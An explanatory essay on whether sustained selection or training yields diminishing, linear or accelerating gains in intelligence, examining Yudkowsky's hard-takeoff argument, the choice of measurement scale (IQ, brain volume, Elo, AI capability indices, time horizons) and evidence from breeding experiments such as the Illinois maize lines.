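# Returns to cognitive optimisation: how to judge whether steady selection or training gives slowing, steady or accelerating gains in intelligence

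## The claim to be judged and the ideas behind it

Returns to cognitive optimisation are the gains in intelligence that come from optimising a mind, or a process that produces minds, for a little longer. Natural selection acted on the brains of human ancestors for millions of years, and computer scientists train neural networks for weeks or months at a time. The question in both cases is whether each further unit of selection or training adds less intelligence than the last, about as much, or more.

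In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that constant natural selection on the human line had produced improvement in brains over time that "seems to have been, roughly, linear or accelerating". Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the claim to support an argument about machines, not as a specialist in fossils.

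Yudkowsky argued that selection had worked on brains without its gains tailing off. Human brains, much the same throughout recorded history, had then worked on a growing stock of knowledge, with gains that looked exponential or faster. An AI that rewrote its own thinking procedures would put any gain in ability straight back into improving itself. He expected that either the improvements would soon stop yielding further improvements, or the system would shoot far past human ability in weeks or hours (the "hard takeoff" of the title). A climb at a pace that people could comfortably follow would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no sign of this in the record. He concluded from biology that the evolution of human intelligence had not met logarithmic returns on processing power, where each equal gain in intelligence requires a fixed multiple of the processing power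 needed for the one before.

People who expect diminishing returns have decent reasons. Yudkowsky himself noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that an unchanged chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal rise in its Elo rating, a scale on which a given gap between two players always means the same odds of winning. A reader who commented on his earlier blog essay, *Optimization and the Singularity*, gave the example of sorting. Programmers went from methods that take about n² steps to sort a list of n items to methods that take about n log n, but that doesn't mean they will one day sort any list in a fixed number of steps. There is a best possible method, and the closer they get to it, the less there is left to gain. Yudkowsky's standard answer to such worries, which he kept when he revised the essay as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*,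 was that selection exerted roughly constant power on the human line, and each increment of improvement does not seem to have taken exponentially more time.

That answer depends on selection pressure having been constant. In *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*, a later discussion thread on the site LessWrong, a reader suggested that the assumption that this pressure had not been rising might be worth exploring. The assumption matters because, if selection on brains intensified as the human lineage evolved, brains could have improved at a steady or even accelerating pace while each unit of selection achieved less and less. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself thought it almost certain that selection on these brains had intensified, though he argued that this left little room for diminishing returns.

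### How selection and training improve a system

Yudkowsky classes both natural selection and human design as optimisation processes, and illustrates the idea with a car. If a car's atoms were rearranged at random, the chance of getting anything that travels would be minute. A process that reliably produces cars must therefore have some power to find the tiny fraction of arrangements that work among an enormous number of possible ones. Human engineers have that power, and so does natural selection, though it works far more slowly.

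Selection works without a designer when individuals in a population differ, some of the differences pass from parent to child, and some of those affect how many surviving offspring an individual leaves. Gene variants that lead to more surviving offspring then make up a slightly larger share of each new generation, while mutation keeps adding new variants at random. Yudkowsky gives the textbook formulas for how this plays out. A new mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and when it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population's size. For a 3 per cent advantage among 100,000 individuals, that is a 6 per cent chance and 768 generations, or roughly 19,000 years for people. The other 94 per cent of such mutations die out by chance, even though they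 are useful.

In evolution, the optimisation pressure is what biologists call selection pressure, meaning how strongly a trait affects the number of surviving offspring. It is specific to each trait, so during a plague a population may be strongly selected for disease resistance but hardly at all for problem-solving. A claim about the evolution of intelligence must count only the selection for problem-solving.

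Training a neural network is a more deliberate business. The network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights, which start out random. A computer runs examples through the formula and measures the error, or loss (for a language model, how badly it predicts the next word). It then works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps:

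$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L(w)$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for a small step size. A training run repeats this step a vast number of times. The usual measure of optimisation is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Operations per day measure the pressure, and total operations measure the cumulative optimisation. Both measures are rough, because a thousand steps on good examples apply more pressure than the same number on poor ones.

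Selection in effect tests variants by counting their offspring, without ever calculating a slope. It also discards nearly everything that happens during a lifetime, as Pope (2023) explains at length in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning, but all of this is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in the balance of traits reaches the next generation. Pope concludes that the route from evolution to human capabilities is a bad analogy for the route from AI training to AI capabilities. Whether or not he is right, generations of selection and steps of training cannot be added up in a common unit, so each process needs its own returns curve on its own axis.

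### Ability over time and ability over effort

Some notation helps from here on. Let $I$ be ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) take over a definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments; suppose for the moment that somebody has a test that measures it. Let $O$ be the cumulative optimisation, all the pushing done so far, and let $P = dO/dt$ be the optimisation pressure, the pushing done per unit of time. The returns curve is the function $R$ that gives ability for each amount of cumulative optimisation:

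$$I = R(O)$$

Returns are linear if $R$ is a straight line, accelerating if it bends upwards and diminishing if it flattens. The pressure $P$ needs its own measure, such as the strength of selection or the number of operations per day, because inferring it from the improvement it caused would make every returns curve a straight line by definition.

Fossils and product launches come with dates attached, so what people usually have in front of them is ability plotted against time. The chain rule links the two graphs. The speed of improvement is

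$$\frac{dI}{dt} = R'(O)\,P$$

which is the gain per unit of optimisation multiplied by the units applied per year. Differentiating once more gives the bend in the graph over time:

$$\frac{d^2I}{dt^2} = R''(O)\,P^2 + R'(O)\,\frac{dP}{dt}$$

The first term on the right comes from the shape of the returns curve. The second comes from changes in pressure and would exist even if returns were linear. A graph over time shows only their sum. When pressure is constant, $dP/dt$ is zero, so the second term is zero and the graph over time bends the same way as the returns curve, because the time axis is then a rescaled optimisation axis. When pressure changes, the two curves can differ in shape. Rising pressure can hide diminishing returns, and falling pressure can make accelerating returns look like a slowdown.

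A small example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a population or program scores 10 at the start, 20 after one period and 40 after a second period of the same length. Plotted against time, its gains accelerate, from 10 points in the first period to 20 in the second. Now suppose the first period contains one unit of optimisation and the amount in the second varies.

| Optimisation in the second period | Gain per unit, first period | Gain per unit, second period | Returns |
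|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (pressure constant) | 10 | 20 | accelerating |
| 2 units (pressure doubled) | 10 | 10 | linear |
| 4 units (pressure quadrupled) | 10 | 5 | diminishing |

The scores are identical in every row, so however precisely we measure them, we need evidence about the input to tell the rows apart.

The effect can also last indefinitely. Suppose a process has logarithmic returns, so that each tenfold increase in cumulative optimisation adds one point of ability. If cumulative optimisation grows tenfold every year, ability rises by one point a year for as long as that growth continues. Somebody who looked only at a graph of ability over time would report linear progress and see no sign of diminishing returns.

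Yudkowsky makes this distinction one of the main points of *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that people who extend growth trends into the future are drawing the wrong graph, and that the right one plots optimisation power in against optimised product out. He applies the same thought to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. He supposes that the difficulty of inventing each generation of chips follows its own curve, and that the smooth exponential in calendar time shows how fast human engineers progressed along it. He adds in a footnote that the chip maker Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep to the expected schedule while the real difficulty changed irregularly. If so, the regularity of Moore's law is partly a result of Intel's budgeting.

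Oddly, then, his evidence on human evolution is a graph against time. He acknowledges this in 2013, where he lists the amount of evolutionary time as "a proxy measure of cumulative selection pressure". Time is a good proxy to the extent that the pressure held steady. So the 2008 sentence contains two factual claims, one about how brains improved over the years and one about how selection behaved over the same years, and the conclusion about returns needs both.

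The notation assumes that a single curve $R$ applies throughout, which holds while the method of improvement stays the same. When the method changes, the process moves to a different curve, and the resulting jump in ability reflects neither the old returns nor extra pressure. Evolution seems to have changed its method rarely. Yudkowsky gives cells, DNA and sexual recombination as examples, and proposes splitting history into epochs at such points and reading a graph over time only within one epoch. In machine learning, people change the training method constantly, which makes it much harder to keep track of which curve applies.

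### What depends on the shape

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2013 Yudkowsky set out to turn Good's idea into a question about returns on investment, which he introduced using the analogy of a nuclear pile.

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. With *k* below one, any burst of neutrons dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons,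 which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a bomb *k* may be around 2.3. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He uses the pile to show how much difference a small change in one number can make. For an AI, that number would be how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

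He then gives a forecast for each range of *k*. He calls the forecast for *k* below one an "intelligence fizzle". In this forecast, most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy improvements are found early, so an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and further rounds of reinvestment add almost nothing. For *w* = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the series goes 6.908, 6.915, and then stays at 6.915. People can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it isn't worth the money. Even the chip industry stalls, because faster chips accomplish hardly more than slow ones.

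The "intelligence combustion" view puts *k* just above one. The world economy is full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. In this scenario, AIs join it as additional workers, no single system matters much next to billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky tentatively credits this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had forecast that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. That would be an upheaval, but it would give people some chance to respond.

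The "intelligence explosion" proper occurs when *k* is far above one, and Yudkowsky's first premise for it is the one from 2008. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he reasons that substantial gains in cognition do not require exponentially growing amounts of optimisation. His own footnote calls this "incredibly oversimplified". Humans also built agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains. An AI could put its gains directly into more hardware, faster processing and better algorithms, so its intelligence should grow much more steeply than people's did.

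Yudkowsky presents these as points on a spectrum that combines several independent questions, including the shape of the returns curve, into one number, *k*. A finding that selection gave diminishing returns would refute a premise of the explosion without establishing the fizzle, because *k* also depends on how much an improved system contributes to the next round of work. Still, the forecasts call for very different preparations, since a fizzle requires almost none and any preparation for an explosion would have to be finished before it began.

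The shape of returns also matters for more modest forecasts, such as extending a line of AI progress on a graph, because they assume something about the input. If returns diminish and the line has stayed straight because developers keep spending more, progress will slow when spending levels off. Constant spending would be enough to keep progress from slowing if returns were linear or accelerating.

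### In what order to judge the claim

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, distrusted this way of arguing. In *Test Near, Apply Far* he wrote that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that they should prove useful in familiar cases before being applied to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, that the claim about natural selection could at least be checked by looking at what other animals do with large and small brains. But he conceded that history usually fits more than one abstraction. By 2013 he was asking for each position on the intelligence explosion to be stated as explicit curves relating cumulative investment to output, so that past observations could rule some of them out.

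That demand largely determines the order of work. The scale comes first, because the shape of a curve depends on the units of ability. The scores 10, 20 and 40 show acceleration, but their logarithms rise in equal steps, whatever the pressure was. A quantity also can't stand in for ability just because it is convenient. Even Yudkowsky, in *New report*, his post announcing the 2013 paper, warned readers against taking the growth of human ancestors' brains as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size.

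The next step is to choose a measure of input for the horizontal axis, which could be years, generations, the strength of selection or the number of arithmetic operations. The gains are worth examining only once both axes are settled, and the best evidence to start with comes from cases where somebody controlled or recorded the selection or training pressure. Breeding experiments meet this condition better than fossils do, and so do training runs in which the method stays fixed.

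If those steps yield a believable curve for evolved brains, the next question is whether it also applies to systems that engineers design. Pope denies that it does, and Yudkowsky treats it as a matter of degree. Feedback, where the improved system does the improving, has to be considered last because it would amplify small errors in the estimated returns curve, just as Yudkowsky expected recursion to "amplify even small roughnesses in the trajectory".

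## Choosing a scale for intelligence

Suppose a program scores 1, 4, 9 and 16 on a test after one, two, three and four units of optimisation. Each unit adds more than the one before, so returns accelerate. If we report the square root of the score instead, returns are steady, and if we report its logarithm, they slow. The versions of the program rank in the same order on all three scales.

| Cumulative optimisation | Score | Square root of score | Logarithm of score (base 2) |
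|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 units | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 units | 9 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 4 units | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Successive gains | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1.17, 0.83 |
| Returns | accelerating | linear | diminishing |

The trick works for any rising curve. Let $g$ be a function that preserves order, so that a higher old score always gives a higher new one, and let $J = g(I)$ be the new score. The bend in the new returns curve is

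$$\frac{d^2J}{dO^2} = g'(I)\,R''(O) + g''(I)\,R'(O)^2$$

The first term on the right has the same sign as the bend in the old curve, and the second comes entirely from the change of scale. If $g$ is the inverse of $R$, then $J = O$ and the curve becomes a straight line, whatever its original shape. So anyone who can choose the scale after seeing the data can make the gains appear slowing, steady or accelerating. Only a change of the form $J = aI + b$, with $a$ positive, is guaranteed to preserve the verdict, because then $g''$ is zero.

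In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes leave them equally useful. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any renumbering that keeps the order will do. His example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, and only the size of the unit is open to choice. Describing gains as "linear", "accelerating" or "diminishing" requires at least an interval scale. Stevens thought intelligence tests were useful ordinal scales intended to approximate interval ones.

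A ratio scale of one quantity can be only an ordinal scale of another. Cubic centimetres are a ratio scale of volume and minutes are a ratio scale of duration, but equal increases in either may not correspond to equal increases in intelligence.

People often argue about returns to cognitive optimisation without specifying a scale for intelligence. Yudkowsky gives no unit of performance for either the "fizzle" argument, that gains become exponentially harder to achieve, or his reply, which is based on human evolution. Both could therefore be true of the same process when it is measured on different scales.

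### Scales for people and animals

IQ is a ranking, although its evenly spaced scores make it look like an interval scale. The makers of a test give it to a large sample of people of the same age, put the raw scores in order, and assign numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Somebody who does better than 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, and somebody who does better than about 98 per cent gets 130. The gaps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because the test makers chose the bell curve. If the whole population became cleverer, the average of a new sample would still be set to 100, which makes IQ close to useless for tracking a species over time. Very high scores are also impossible to calibrate, since a score of 200 would correspond to roughly one person in 76 billion, and far fewer people than that are alive.

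Brain volume avoids both problems, and fossil skulls preserve it. What nobody knows is how ability rises with volume. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, describe an attempt of 1999 by Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh to convert one into the other. They gave 116 primates from 12 genera a test of flexibility, in which an animal learns which cue earns a reward and the experimenter then switches the cues. From the results they estimated the scores of extinct hominins with the formula

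$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{cranial capacity in cm}^3 - 7.2$$

Because this formula is linear, the reconstructed history of ability speeds up or slows down exactly when volume does, so it can't provide separate evidence on whether ability accelerated. The formula also puts Neanderthals, whose braincases were larger than ours, level with modern humans or above them.

Biologists often correct brain size for body size, since large animals have large brains. The usual correction, the encephalisation quotient, divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. The quotient depends on which line the biologist fitted to get the expected mass, and it goes up if a species shrinks while its brain stays the same size. Among nonhuman primates, plain brain mass seems to predict cognitive performance better than the corrected measure does, according to the evidence that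 Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues review.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead, by dissolving brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei and counting a sample. She found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, and about 257 billion in the African elephant's, with fewer than 6 billion in the cortex. A neuron count has a true zero and an obvious unit, but it leaves out how the neurons connect, and whether humans rank well above or well below elephants depends on which neurons one counts. Fossils don't preserve neurons, so counts for extinct species must be estimated from brain volume.

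A more direct approach is to score what animals do. In 2011 Reader, Hager and Laland searched more than 4,000 articles for field reports of five behaviours in 62 primate species: tool use, innovation, social learning, deception, and getting at hidden or protected food. Species that scored high on one tended to score high on the others, and a single factor, which later authors call G, accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. G correlated at 0.48 with an earlier ranking of primates from laboratory tasks. The two measures therefore agree reasonably well on order, but G is measured in standard deviations across the sampled species, and it is unclear why one standard deviation should be the same amount of intelligence among lemurs as among apes. Researchers also dispute whether G is the same thing as the general factor in human test scores. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues extend G to 68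 extinct species, but largely by using braincase volume, so the fossil values have the same problem as the 1999 formula.

### Definitions meant for any mind

Yudkowsky offered a scale of his own in October 2008, in the post *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the outcomes that could have happened, find the ones at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved, and compute

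$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{size of the whole set of outcomes}}{\text{size of the part at least as good}}$$

A result that only one random outcome in a million would match counts as about 20 bits of "optimisation power", and one in a trillion as about 40. This measures what a system achieves rather than the optimisation pressure that went into making it, so it belongs on the vertical axis, with ability.

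A scale in bits has a natural zero, since a random result scores about zero on average. The score still depends on which preferences are used, how outcomes are counted, and the choice to take a logarithm. If a system gains one bit per unit of work, its returns are linear in bits, but the improbability of its results doubles with each unit.

Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* found awkward cases. One compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In one task all the digits must be the same, which leaves two acceptable answers and earns 9,999,999 bits. In the other the digits must form a music file that plays a pleasant song. Millions of times more answers are acceptable, so it earns fewer bits, though it is plainly the harder job. Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string would indeed be harder for a searcher who could only guess and be told right or wrong,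 and that it looks easy because people see the short program that solves it. That seems correct to me only as a defence of the definition

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits does not track how much ability a task takes. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and fills the solar system with instruments to check that it is gone. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes account of resources and breadth as well as bits in any one domain. He accepted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems.

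Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and each ten bits of extra program length cuts an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

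The reward in each environment can't exceed 1 and the weights have a finite sum, so the score has a ceiling. An agent that kept improving forever would therefore eventually show diminishing returns, however it improved. Also, no program can compute $K$ in general, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

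### Ratings, benchmarks and time horizons

Elo ratings come from chess, and they have a better claim to equal intervals than anything above. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by $\Delta$ points, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76 per cent. After each game, the players' ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any expected result, so the zero is arbitrary. A rating also applies only to one game and one pool of players, and does not measure ability elsewhere.

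The choice of scale matters even here. The formula makes A's odds $10^{\Delta/400}$ to one, so the odds double with about every 120 points. If a chess program gains 120 points each time its computing power doubles, its rating grows logarithmically with computing power, the pattern Yudkowsky cited as a reason to expect diminishing returns. But its odds against a fixed opponent grow linearly, because doubling the computing power doubles the odds. If the program gained 200 points per doubling, its odds would grow faster than its computing power.

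Researchers mostly test language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a known way of scoring the answers. Accuracy, the share of problems solved, is easy to interpret, but it stops at 100 per cent, and a model scoring near 0 or 100 per cent can improve a great deal with little change in its score. Accuracy also depends on the mix of problems, so the same improvement in a model can raise accuracy by 5 percentage points on one benchmark and 20 on another.

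Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research institute Epoch AI publishes to get round this. They assume that each model $m$ has one capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which together produce an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

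A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, which is an advantage when plotting capability against either.

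Benchmark scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fixing both by rescaling and shifting the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. On the ARC-AGI curve, a model that rose from 130 to 170 in steps of ten points would score about 4, 25, 72, 96 and 99 per cent. Its progress would seem to accelerate and then stall, even though it gained the same number of index points at each step.

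Epoch AI calls the index linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in it. The ECI is an interval scale only on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, shifted and stretched. *Position* (2025) makes the more general point that an ability fitted in this way is a parameter of a particular statistical model, which is different from measured accuracy. The link between older and newer tests is another weakness. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models yet do well. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a similar scale for a price index, first fixes a set of anchor benchmarks so that sparse recent results can't distort the link between older and newer tests.

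A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also make it count twice towards the number, without changing any model's answers.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses human time as its scale. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of an hour means that the model succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

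The ECI fits the logarithm of the horizon well. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, a straight line from capability to log horizon accounted for 85 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). Their formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 180 minutes for GPT-5. Some of this agreement may come from the shared method, since both measures treat performance as an S-curve function of the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, and METR already expresses difficulty as a logarithm.

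### Three models on two scales

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) at 125.8 on the institute's capabilities index. Epoch lists OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 155.6. METR estimates the three models' time horizons at about 3.5, 214 and 719 minutes, respectively.

| | ECI | Horizon in minutes | Doublings of the horizon |
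|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24.2 | 210.5 | 5.9 |
| Gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 505 | 1.7 |
| Later gain divided by earlier gain | 0.23 | 2.4 | 0.29 |

If developers had spent the same amount of optimisation on each of the two gains, returns would look strongly accelerating when measured in minutes and sharply diminishing when measured in index points. But the inputs surely differed, if only because the earlier gain took nearly two and a half years and the later one six months, so the table alone supports neither conclusion.

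The two measures almost entirely agree about the models. At the launch of the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, and the last column of the table follows much the same pattern as the first. Nearly all of the conflict comes from the choice to count the horizon in minutes or in doublings.

The horizons are not strictly comparable, because the values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, before METR corrected its method in March and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The correction is too small to change the result. If GPT-5's horizon were 171 minutes instead of 214, the later gain would still be more than three times the earlier one in minutes, and well under half of it in doublings. The uncertainty in the ECI doesn't reverse the result either. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from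 152.3 to 163.1, and even its top is only about 13 points above GPT-5's score.

### Reasons for preferring one scale

People who find this unsatisfying usually look for a scale that matters outside the test, such as money. Dollars are equal units, but how many of them an ability earns also depends on the market. A self-driving car that still needs a person at the wheel is worth little more than an ordinary car, while one that doesn't also saves a driver's wages, so a small final improvement in ability can produce most of the value. Competition can have the opposite effect. Once several programs translate equally well, the price of a translation falls towards the cost of running them, even if the translations keep getting better.

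Intelligence can also be measured by the chance of winning, since success in chess, business or natural selection often depends on how one does against rivals. But this measure can show slowing, steady or accelerating gains, depending on how it is expressed. If a player starts level with an opponent and gains 200 rating points at a time, their expected score rises from 50 per cent to 76, 91 and 97, which looks like diminishing returns. The same gains look steady in rating points and accelerating in odds, which roughly triple each time.

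A time horizon does not measure human time saved. Time saved is perhaps the most natural defence of counting minutes, since ten hours saved is twice as much as five, but to calculate it from a time horizon, one would also need to know how often tasks of each length come up and how much time people spend catching the failures. A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Copying out a phone book takes far longer than copying one page and needs more patience, but no more intelligence.

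Each of these scales therefore introduces a shape that has nothing to do with how the mind improved. Some still suit a given purpose better than others. An employer may reasonably care about hours, while an argument about self-improving machines depends on how quickly a system can produce the next improvement. That would be a sound reason to prefer such a scale, but nobody has one that covers both hominins and language models.

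The practical rule is to name the scale along with the verdict, as in "linear in index points", and then to check whether the verdict holds on a reasonable alternative scale. Doublings can replace minutes, the odds of a right answer can replace accuracy, and a behavioural score not derived from brain volume can replace brain volume. The rule extends a principle of Stevens's, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes as using only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate scale replaces another. Some findings hold on every scale that preserves the order of ability, such as that a program needed one unit of optimisation to match a weak player and ten more to match a strong one, or that a program has stopped improving altogether.

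## Experiments in which the strength of selection is known

Breeders decide which individuals reproduce and can record how much better those parents were than the rest, so gains can be plotted against a measured strength of selection. But the longest records are of the contents of maize kernels and the growth of bacteria, and the experiments on brains and learning are much shorter.

### The breeder's equation

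Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, $S$, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population they came from. The response, $R$, is the change in the average in the next generation. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genes whose effects add up, so that parents pass those effects on reliably.

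Suppose a field of maize averages 10.9 per cent protein, and the breeder sows only seed from ears that average 11.9. $S$ is then one percentage point. If $h^2$ is 0.25, the next crop will average 11.15 per cent. The other three-quarters of the parents' advantage came from good soil and other things that the seed doesn't carry. With the same $S$ every year, ten generations add 2.5 points and twenty add 5. In general, the total gain after $t$ generations is

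$$I_t - I_0 = h^2\,(S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_t)$$

The sum in brackets measures cumulative optimisation, so the returns curve is a straight line with slope $h^2$. The breeder knows $S$ before the next generation exists, so the line is not straight merely by definition. It stays straight only while heritability is constant, and only in units in which the effects of the genes add up.

Selection need not use up the variation quickly. Without new mutations, no breeder can go beyond the best combination of the genes already present, but that combination can be far better than any living individual's. For example, if 100 genes each have a good variant that adds one unit and that half of the population carries, the average individual scores 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The best possible score is 100, which is ten standard deviations above the average, so nobody would ever find such an individual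 by searching an ordinary population.

### What bends the line

Variation does run out eventually. In a small breeding population, chance alone removes a fraction $1/(2N)$ of the heritable variation every generation, where $N$ is the effective number of breeding individuals. If the first generation's response is $R_1$ and later responses shrink in step with the variation, the total is

$$R_1\left[1 + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N}\right) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N}\right)^2 + \dots\right] = 2N R_1$$

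The geneticist Alan Robertson showed in 1960 that the most total gain a breeder can expect from a fixed stock of additive genes is 2$N$ times the first generation's response, where $N$ is the effective population size. Half of that gain arrives within about 1.4$N$ generations. For a line bred from 30 pairs at a time, $N$ is about 60, so the limit is 120 times the first response, and the line gets halfway there within about 83 generations. New mutations add to the stock, so the total gain can exceed this limit.

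A response can also stop while plenty of variation remains, because changing the trait further harms the organism in some other way. If the plants with the least protein produce seeds that don't sprout, natural selection undoes the breeder's progress every year. Breeders can check for this by reversing the direction of selection. The trait should respond at once if natural selection was holding it in place, but would hardly change if the line had lost its variation.

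*What is adaptation by natural selection?* defines diminishing-returns epistasis as the tendency of helpful mutations to give smaller advantages to organisms that are already fitter. A mutation that speeds up growth by 10 per cent in an unimproved bacterium might add only 3 per cent in an improved one, perhaps because an earlier mutation had already relieved the same bottleneck. The supply of helpful mutations can stay the same while each adds less to fitness.

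### Maize kernels and bacterial growth

In 1896 breeders in Illinois began selecting maize from a single population for high or low protein and for high or low oil, with one generation a year. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize*, a century of selection changed protein from 8–12 per cent to 32 per cent in the high line and 4 per cent in the low line. Oil went from 4–6 per cent to 20 per cent in the high line and 1 per cent in the low line.

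An early news item, *The Effects of Selection* (1915), allows a rough check on whether gains slowed, held steady or accelerated. It gives the protein levels reached in experiments that had lasted up to 17 years. The rates below assume that the protein lines had run for all 17 years.

| Protein in the kernel | Start | After 17 years | After 100 years | Points per year, early | Points per year, later |
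|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High line | 10.9% | 14.83% | 32% | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Low line | 10.9% | 7.71% | 4% | −0.19 | −0.04 |

The high line kept almost the same pace for a century, while the low line slowed to less than a quarter of its early pace, even though both came from the same maize and the same kind of selection. The result also depends on the scale used, since the high line's proportional growth fell from about 1.8 per cent a year to 0.9. These rates are measured per generation rather than per unit of $S$, and $S$ changes whenever the spread between plants does.

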